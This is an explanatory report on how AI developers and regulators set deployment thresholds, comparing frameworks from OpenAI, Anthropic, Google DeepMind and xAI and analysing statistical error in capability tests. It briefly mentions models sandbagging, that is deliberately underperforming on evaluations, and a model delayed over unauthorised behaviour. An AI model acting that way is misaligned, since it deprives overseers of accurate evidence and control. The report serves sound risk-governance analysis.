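# Fixed thresholds, expiry dates and accepted evaluators in AI deployment decisions

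## What a deployment gate decides, and the three choices behind it

At a deployment gate, an AI developer or a government decides whether to release a model, release it with conditions, or hold it back. Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The evaluations relevant here mostly cover abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, while other tests cover offensive text and wrong answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on large-scale risks, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

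Gates of this kind began as company policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates models, twelve developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for testing for severe risks and acting on the results. The first dates from September 2023. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The US government sees some models before the public does. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, it asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's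 RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### What happens in a capability evaluation

An evaluation needs tasks, a way for the model to attempt them, and someone to interpret the results. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes evaluations that require very different amounts of resources. In the least demanding, software puts a fixed set of questions to the model and marks the answers. These tests run quickly but often give only partial insight. In the most demanding, researchers ask novices to carry out a simulated version of a dangerous procedure, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. These studies reflect the actual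 risk more closely, but they take much longer and need human experts.

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, which some developers call a scaffold. This is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software that the model uses to work on a task. The harness might let the model type commands, read the results, keep notes and try again after an error. Two teams that give the same model the same tasks can get different scores if they use different harnesses.

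Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens scores zero on it, but that score doesn't show what someone who got around the refusal could learn. OpenAI therefore commits to testing at the most capable settings, with the best harness it can find and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If it planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with a copy can run and retrain), it would also retrain the model for the task, since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI still treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better harnesses.

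### A model that scores 15

In a fictional example, a developer wants to release a new model. Its testers give the model 100 cyberattack tasks. Before the test, the developer chose a cut-off score of 20, so a model that solves 20 or more tasks is over the line and one that solves fewer is under it. This model solves 15, which puts it under the line.

The cut-off on these 100 tasks stands in for a capability threshold, which is a described ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. Here the ability might be breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection of its weights against theft. At 15, the developer proposes to release with the safeguards it already has.

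### From a score to a decision

The decision to release a model comes after three other steps: scoring it (for example, 15 out of 100), judging its ability from that score, and estimating the risk that remains after safeguards. Each of the four steps requires an assumption that the one before it did not.

To treat the score of 15 as the model's result, rather than the result of one afternoon's work with one harness, the developer must assume that elicitation was good and that the model was not deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". Frontier Model Forum lists sandbagging among the things that testers need to rule out when they see a low score.

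To infer an ability from a score, the developer assumes that the tasks measure the ability it is worried about. If the 100 tasks are short puzzles, while a real intrusion takes days of work, a model could be good at either one and bad at the other. OpenAI handles this step with some caution. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", performance levels set in advance which suggest that a model *may* have reached a dangerous ability. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and makes what the company calls a holistic judgement, which takes into account how sound the test methods were. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside evaluator. Anthropic, which makes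 the Claude models, leaves this step even more open. It writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

A model with dangerous capabilities causes harm only if someone wants to misuse it, gets access to it and gets past its filters, or if the model does the damage on its own initiative. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accordingly calls capabilities an indirect proxy for risk. For the third step, OpenAI uses a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. This method assumes that the list is complete and that a filter that stopped hired testers will also stop everyone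 else.

The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The decision depends on a view of how much remaining risk is acceptable, which no test provides. The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. Two developers could agree on the score, the ability and the remaining risk, and still make different decisions.

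A test from late 2026 shows that even a very clear score leaves much to decide in the later steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and expected no model released that year to break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 a run, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

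The test did not show whether the model could have stayed unnoticed, because the simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real one, with no cloud services, real users or security team watching for intruders. *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a summary of Guardian reporting by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, describes these limits. It also reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the test network was probably better defended than many real ones, and the institute thinks its results understate the model's ability. On balance, the evidence for a dangerous ability is strong. The risk from the public product has to be judged separately, because the institute tested a version without the usual guardrails against cyberattacks, while OpenAI requires separate vetting before customers can use the public model's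 cyber functions.

### Failing by being too capable

Software teams use a different kind of gate. Before they ship a new version of a program, they run a set of automated checks. A higher score means the product is better and can ship more easily. If only 60 of 100 checks pass, the programmers go back and fix the code.

At a deployment gate for dangerous capabilities, a high score makes a model harder to deploy. A model that solves 30 of the 100 cyberattack tasks is probably more useful than one that solves fewer, but it "fails" because it is too capable for its present safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and rarely tries to make the model worse at the tasks. OpenAI states in its framework that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

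The reversal also means that a poor test set-up in a capability evaluation makes the model look safe, so a developer in a hurry has no incentive to fix it. In ordinary software, a poor set-up tends to make the product look broken, which gives the team a strong incentive to fix the set-up.

A model can get through the gate in two ways. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for the second route by describing deployment safeguards, and nine also state conditions for halting deployment.

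OpenAI's Astra took the second route in 2026. In August, the company said that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and continued testing, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release and planned to limit access to the cyber capabilities, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold.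 Here's why it matters*.

OpenAI treated the successor the same way in November. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and described the model's safeguards as the strongest it had yet applied, according to safety documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller, separately approved group.

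Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026. A model first reached the framework's highest level in those same weeks.

Holding a model back entirely is rarer. In the best-known recent case, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The problem was the model's tendencies more than its capabilities, and the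 decision did not depend on a capability score. Filtering users' requests does little to prevent unauthorised actions that users didn't request.

Some gates come before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

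### Three questions about the 15

The fictional model completed 15 of 100 tasks, below the cut-off of 20, and has not yet been released. Whether the developer should release it depends on three choices made outside the test.

If the developer treats the cut-off of 20 as a rule, a score of 15 means the model is released with its existing safeguards. If the cut-off is one piece of evidence among several, someone still has to ask which 15 tasks the model solved and how good the harness was. If those 15 include the hardest in the set, a careful reviewer might well want stronger safeguards anyway. Judgement can take account of what the score leaves out, but it is harder to check than a fixed rule and easier to bend under commercial pressure.

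One of the choices behind a deployment gate is how long a test result stays valid. Suppose that two months after release someone builds a better harness, and the same model, with no further training, now solves 21 tasks. The original test may still have been sound when it was run. The developer could have given the result an expiry date, promised to test again after certain events, or done neither. OpenAI commits to reassessing its evaluations as elicitation techniques change, and to looking again when a significant new feature makes an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable.

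Who runs the test can also affect the result. The developer knows the model best and can switch off its refusals, but it could lose sales if the score is 21. An outside evaluator has less at stake but may also have less time and access. Given one week and only the public version of the model, an outside team might record a 9, which would be less accurate than the developer's score.

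## Kinds of threshold: test scores, described abilities and levels of risk

The cut-off of 20 tasks in the fictional example is only one of the lines that developers and lawmakers draw, and they call all of them thresholds. Five kinds matter at a deployment gate:

- Training compute is the amount of calculation that went into making the model.
- A cut-off score is a number on a particular test.
- A described ability is a statement, in words, of something dangerous that the model can do or help a person do.
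- A level of risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
- A relative threshold compares the model with models already on the market.

### Training compute

Lawmakers mostly use training compute to decide which models a law covers. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, a little under the EU threshold, and using twice as much text would put the model over it.

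A developer knows a model's training compute before running any tests, and a regulator can check it against computing records. Compute is therefore an easy first filter, but it is crude because two models with the same compute can differ greatly in how much information about viruses they can provide. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, protects its models' reasoning traces because a rival who trains on them can reproduce advanced abilities with far less compute.

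OpenAI uses compute thresholds only where the law does. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, uses them to determine which models are covered, but its own Preparedness Framework does not use them.

### Cut-off scores

Anyone with the test, the model and the harness can check whether the model scores above a cut-off. Choosing a meaningful cut-off is harder, as xAI's attempts show.

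In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) gave 15% as an example of a limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, and left the real choice to a later version. The draft also listed scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language models of the time, so models on the market already scored more than twice the example limit.

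The framework xAI (2025) published at the end of that year set two fixed numerical thresholds. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a private set on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

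Neither number limits what a model can do. A model that knows a lot about pathogens can meet the 1-in-20 limit by refusing to answer, so the limit tests safeguards. It is also looser than it sounds, because if each rewording of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 14 rewordings has about a 51% chance of getting at least one.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls these thresholds "near-meaningless", arguing that meeting them is little evidence of safety. It also notes that xAI made an exception for Grok Code Fast 1. The company had argued that the model's MASK results raised no serious concern because it was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant, but the written limit had no exemption for coding models. An outsider could point this out because the limit was a number on a public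 test.

xAI has since dropped both numbers. Under the framework in force since 30 June 2026, it reviews "risk tiers" that it does not spell out, adds safety margins, and makes a judgement based on all the evidence. This may well assess danger better than the old limits did, but a critic would find it much harder to show that xAI had broken its own rule.

Thresholds based on test scores can go out of date quickly. Magic, a coding start-up and one of the twelve developers in METR's comparison, promised in its 2024 policy to bring in a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming-contest problems. By January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek was reporting 65.9% for its R1 model. Within months, the score Magic had chosen as a warning sign had become ordinary for a good coding model. LiveCodeBench's organisers also keep adding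 new problems, so a score of 50% does not represent the same achievement from one year to the next.

OpenAI uses cut-off scores for a more limited purpose. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has it. A model that cannot answer written questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a novice through the work, provided it was trying. But even a model that answers them all might give poor guidance when a culture dies for no obvious reason.

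### Described abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their main thresholds in words. The thresholds for biological weapons are the easiest to compare, because all three companies have them. These thresholds often cover chemical weapons too, and Google DeepMind's also covers radiological and nuclear weapons (together known as CBRN). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for less severe but still significant harm.

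| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model helps with | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not specified |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and using a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse, without one of the few world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
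| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself with laboratory equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new biological one from start to finish | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
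| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

The last column matters because it fixes the comparison at a past date. If OpenAI compared each new model with the tools available today, which include other strong AI models, the new model would seldom add much and might never cross the threshold.

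Across subjects, OpenAI generally rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing way of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up a new way with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The ability in the fictional cyber example would probably meet this threshold. OpenAI's newer governance framework keeps the biological definitions of High and Critical almost unchanged but calls them Tier 2 and Tier 3.

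Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most recently changed of the six. The company revised it in May 2026 to better match the threat it was worried about. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses for non-novel weapons, over a wider range of uses. It recommends that all developers in this position make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with novel weapons. This would probably require security that can withstand well-resourced groups trying to steal the model's weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

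Wording like this stays close to the actual danger and remains useful when a benchmark becomes easy, but it is much harder to check. Someone has to decide what counts as "significantly help" or "meaningful" assistance, usually with biologists, unpublished results and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

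Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to link its written descriptions of critical levels to tests. Its staff work out how an attack might happen, test the model on the abilities it would require, and try to give the model the tools and computing power that later products might have. For each critical level they set an "alert threshold", which may combine scores with expert opinion. The alert is meant to come early, since the model might otherwise reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers the alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, usually safeguards. If it finds that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead move the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because an alert that goes off too early is useless, but an outsider who sees only the new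 threshold cannot tell whether the company fixed a badly set threshold or relaxed its standards.

Even after all this work, the answer can be vague. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's safety report on the model, which came out in October 2026. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was *approaching* the critical level for biological information, but it had put new safeguards in place anyway. OpenAI has gone further in some cases and treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it.

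### Levels of risk

Unlike a described ability, a level of risk accounts for how many people would misuse the model and how well the filters work. To set a risk threshold, a developer has to choose how severe a harm it is concerned with and the highest probability of that harm it will accept.

Thresholds can differ widely in how severe a harm they require, even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of casualties. Its governance framework includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, because Californian law sets its threshold at about that level.

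A hypothetical calculation shows how probability affects the level of risk. Suppose that 2,000 people a year want to make a biological weapon and have some basic training, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. That gives 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. A new model triples the chance for anyone who gets past its filters, which stop nine people out of ten. The 200 who get through now account for 0.006 attacks a year and the other 1,800 for 0.018. The total is 0.024, which is 0.004 more than without the model. If an attack kills 10,000 people, the model adds 40 expected deaths a year.

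If the filters stop only half of the 2,000, the same calculation gives 200 expected deaths. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but nobody has good data on how many would-be attackers there are or how often they would succeed. A developer that wants a lower estimate can therefore choose lower inputs without saying anything plainly false.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control over a model, and xAI commits to similar estimates. Neither company sets a maximum acceptable probability in its rules for accepting risk. Other industries have such figures. US nuclear regulators, for instance, have a target of no more than one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

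*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) measures how far developers are from that practice. It scores each company's published framework against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk-management standards in AI and in high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is prepared to accept.

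The scores are for written commitments, so a company with strict private limits would still score badly. The standard is also hard to meet, because a nuclear engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate from decades of records, but no such records exist for AI-assisted bioterrorism. Still, a company that releases a dangerous model has accepted some amount of risk even if it hasn't written down how much, and the low scores mean that outsiders can't find out. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have rewritten their frameworks since the study, and none has added a figure for the risk it accepts.

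### Relative thresholds

Suppose the fictional cyber model had solved 22 tasks, above the cut-off of 20, and a rival's public model had solved 25. The fictional model's developer could argue that holding it back would protect nobody, because an attacker would use the rival's model.

Google DeepMind explicitly allows for this argument. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. The company reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection of a model's weights when comparable models have weaker protection.

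Anthropic permits the argument too, but adds reporting and approval requirements. If the company judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from existing models.

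Outsiders can check part of a relative claim more easily than they can check most other claims, because they can run the same test on two public models and try to get past the filters of both. They can't check a comparison with a rival's unreleased model.

The comparison is seriously flawed as a threshold, though, because the permitted risk can keep rising. If each developer may add 10% to the risk of the most dangerous model on sale, the permitted risk more than doubles after eight releases, without any single developer taking a large step. A careless company can also lower the standard for everyone by releasing a strong model with poor filters. Attackers do not all use the same model, so a second dangerous model can reach people the first did not. The argument is sound when the rival's model really is as easy to misuse, but developers have a strong incentive to conclude that too soon.

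Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a release until it has.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice combines several kinds of threshold. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, set out a four-step procedure for companies that sign the chapter.

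1. For each systemic risk, the company defines risk tiers. These must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, and they may also include its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. For risks outside the Code's four named categories (CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), the company may use other criteria if tiers do not suit them.
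2. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and whether all of them together are. It also has to justify that method.
3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the test, for tests that fail to bring out the model's best performance, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off.
4. Under Measure 4.2, the company goes ahead with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon may not be, it must first act, for example by withholding or withdrawing the model, restricting access, adding safeguards or assessing the risk again.

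In the cyber example, suppose the developer believes real danger starts at 30 tasks. A cut-off of 20 leaves a margin of 10. If past experience suggests that a better harness could add 12 tasks within a few months, that margin is too small, and the cut-off should be 18 or lower. The model that solved 15 would still pass.

The Code contains no figure for acceptable risk. Each company chooses its own standard and must defend it, so standards can differ widely between companies. Some of the resulting tiers are hard to measure. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds, but the difference between the first and the second depends partly on whether a model gives "material" or "substantial" help. OpenAI has no developed tiers for harmful manipulation and argues that monitoring after release works better there than testing beforehand.

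OpenAI's top cyber tier, Tier 3, has the same wording as the Critical threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had met that threshold. If OpenAI still uses these tiers, Astra has reached the highest one. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have to describe a fourth.

### One biological ability, five verdicts

A hypothetical model with the 300 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens of the earlier example may be able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Its developer has set a cut-off of 40% on a virology test and will accept at most 10 expected deaths a year from misuse. The evidence below is invented.

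| Kind of threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^24 operations, under the EU line of 10^25 | No special assessment needed |
| Cut-off score | 44% on the virology test | Hold the model back |
| Described ability | In a laboratory study, novices with the model do slightly better than those without it, and experts can't rule out meaningful help | Treat the threshold as crossed and release with strong filters |
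| Level of risk | 40 expected deaths a year, even with filters that stop nine attackers in ten | Release only to vetted laboratories |
| Relative threshold | A rival's public model scores 46% and has weaker filters | Release to everyone, with filters like the rival's |

Some of the disagreement comes from the evidence. The virology test consists of written questions, while the laboratory study involves people doing hands-on work, so a model could quite possibly do well on the test and add little in the laboratory. The compute figure has almost no bearing on biology. The two verdicts at the bottom could rest on the same facts about the model. They differ over whether the developer should answer for the harm its model may cause or only for what the model adds to a market that is already dangerous.

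The level of risk also depends on who gets the model. To reduce expected deaths from 40 to 10, the developer has to keep three-quarters of would-be attackers from using it at all. The developer might do that by vetting customers, but not by improving the model's score on the virology test.

Google DeepMind uses nearly all of these thresholds in sequence. A model's size and its scores on general tests help the company decide whether an updated version needs a full assessment. Early-warning tests show whether the model may be near a described ability. If it has reached one, the company estimates the remaining risk and may then take rival models into account. Because this comparison comes last, it can lead the company to accept a model that every earlier stage indicated was dangerous.

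## How measurement error produces wrong passes and wrong blocks

The fictional model's measured score of 15 could be wrong. The developer makes a false pass if it releases the model with its existing safeguards when the model is really over the threshold, and a false block if it holds the model back when the model is really under. Some of the error comes from chance, and testers can reduce it by using more tasks. The rest comes from how they set up the test, and using more tasks makes the score more precise without correcting this error.

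### Chance in a test of 100 tasks

The model's true rate is the share of tasks it would solve with its present harness, given an endless supply of cyberattack tasks like the developer's 100. Nobody can observe this rate, because the 100 tasks are only a sample. A model with a true rate of 25% solves 25 out of 100 tasks on average, but it may solve 30 in one test and 19 in another.

Assume for now that real danger starts at a true rate of 20%, so the cut-off of 20 leaves no safety margin. If the tasks are independent of each other, the binomial distribution gives the probability that a model with true rate p solves exactly k of n tasks:

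P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. A model passes with any score from 0 to 19, so its chance of passing is the sum of those 20 probabilities. For a true rate of 25%, the sum is just under 0.10, so about one in ten such models would pass despite being clearly above the threshold. A model with a true rate of 15%, which is below the threshold, has an 11% chance of solving 20 or more tasks and being wrongly held back.

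A cautious developer might require that any model with a true rate of 20% or more pass at most 5% of the time, which people usually call being 95% sure. A model at exactly 20% solves 13 or fewer tasks 4.7% of the time and 14 or fewer 8.0% of the time. The highest passing score is therefore 13, so the fictional model, which scored 15, would fail.

The stricter rule blocks more safe models. One with a true rate of 15% now passes only about a third of the time. With 400 tasks, the developer can keep the same 5% limit and pass models that solve up to 66 tasks (16.5%). The same safe model then passes about four times out of five.

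| True rate | Chance of passing if 19 of 100 is the highest passing score | If 13 of 100 is the highest | If 66 of 400 is the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 15% | 89% | 35% | 82% |
| 20% | 46% | 5% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |

These figures are correct only if the tasks are independent, and real tasks often aren't. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, and a model that can solve one task in a group can solve all five. The test then contains only 20 independent tasks. Under the original cut-off, a model with a true rate of 25% would pass 23% of the time instead of 10%.

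Running the same tasks again doesn't solve this problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit METR, describes software tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, which reduces the effect of luck on the mixed tasks, but a seventh run would reveal little about how the model would do on tasks outside the set.

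Many tests also have far fewer than 400 tasks. OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-5.5 could speed up AI research included 20 internal engineering problems, 30 data-science competitions and 41 bugs from the company's own experiments. With 20 independent tasks and a threshold of 20%, a model would meet the 95% standard only if it solved none of them.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends working out beforehand how many tasks a test needs and reporting the uncertainty with the result. It also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of tasks and taking the reported score from another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score. This prevents testers from tuning the set-up to the tasks they report,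 but it leaves fewer tasks for the final score. If the developer in the example kept 25 of its 100 tasks for that score, a model would meet the 95% standard only if it solved at most one of them. A model with a true rate of 15% would do so about 9% of the time.

### Safety margins in measurement standards

Laboratories that check scales, voltmeters and water samples have dealt with this problem for decades. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires attention to the decision rule, which describes how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states that something meets a requirement (as quoted in *Decision Rule Guidance*, a 2024 guide for calibration laboratories). "Pass below 20" is not enough, because it leaves out the uncertainty. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, likewise argues in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that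 simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own.

The mathematics is in a guide called JCGM 106. OIML, the international organisation that coordinates legal measurement, reproduces the guide in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, which nobody can see, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band. At a deployment gate, the tolerance limit corresponds to the level of real concern, the acceptance limit to the cut-off score, and the guard band to the safety margin.

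Under "simple acceptance" the two limits are the same, as in the example with 20% and 20 tasks. OIML warns that the chance of a wrong decision can then reach 50% when a measurement is close to the limit. Laboratories that use this rule usually also require the measurement to be precise enough for its purpose.

Under "guarded acceptance" the acceptance limit is stricter than the tolerance limit, commonly by two standard uncertainties. This keeps the probability of wrongly accepting an item to 2.3% at most if the errors follow a normal distribution. For a model with a true rate of 20%, exactly at the tolerance limit, the standard deviation of the score on 100 tasks is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the margin is 8 tasks and the cut-off is 12. Using 400 tasks halves the margin from 8 percentage points to 4, because the standard deviation only doubles to 8 tasks. The cut-off is then 64 tasks, or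 16%.

"Guarded rejection" gives the benefit of the doubt to whoever is being measured. In OIML's example, police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% should issue a speeding ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more if they want to be 99.9% sure that the driver broke a limit of 100 km/h.

A developer could apply the same idea and hold back a model only when it is 95% sure that the true rate is above 20%, which would require the model to solve at least 28 tasks. If the model solves 13 or fewer, the developer can be 95% sure that the true rate is below 20%. Scores from 14 to 27, including the fictional model's 15, give that confidence in neither direction, so the outcome depends on whether the developer has to show that the model is safe or someone else has to show that it is dangerous.

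Guard bands can also cause many wrong rejections. In a factory example in the guide, 90 of every 100 resistors meet the specification. After inspection with a guard band, only about 1 of the 84 accepted resistors is faulty, but 7 of the 16 rejected ones are good.

The same arithmetic is less favourable for AI models. Suppose that 90 out of 100 models have a true rate of 15% and the other 10 have a true rate of 25%. If models must score 13 or lower to pass, the rule blocks almost all of the 10 dangerous models, but also about 59 of the safe ones. A developer that finds that most of its blocks were mistakes will be under pressure to relax the rule, even if the rule works as intended. Using 400 tasks would cut wrong blocks to about 16.

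### Choosing a margin from the cost of each mistake

The 95% standard is a convention. A developer could instead base the margin on how serious a wrong pass would be compared with a wrong block. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of mistakes.

Let P be the probability that the model is over the threshold, given all the evidence. Let B be the cost of a false block and R the cost of a false pass. If the developer releases the model, the expected cost of a mistake is P × R. If it blocks the model, the expected cost is (1 − P) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

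P × R > (1 − P) × B

Adding P × B to both sides gives P × (B + R) > B. The developer should therefore block the model when

P > B / (B + R)

The limit is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1/20, or 5%, if a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false block.

To use the rule, the developer needs a value for P, the probability that this particular model is over the threshold. P is different from the 5% in the stricter test, which is how often a model exactly at the threshold would pass. P depends partly on what the developer believed before the test. If the developer initially considered every true rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, a score of 15 out of 100 gives a P of about 12%. A developer whose previous model had already solved 25 would have good reason to consider higher rates more likely from the start, which would raise P.

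With the same neutral starting point, the cost rule leads to these cut-offs:

| Cost of a false pass | Block if P is above | Highest passing score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false block | 50% | 19 |
| 4 times as much | 20% | 16 |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 13 |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 10 |

The first row is the developer's original rule, which passes everything below 20 with no margin. A developer that uses this rule is in effect assuming that releasing a dangerous model is no worse than delaying a safe one, an assumption few would defend openly.

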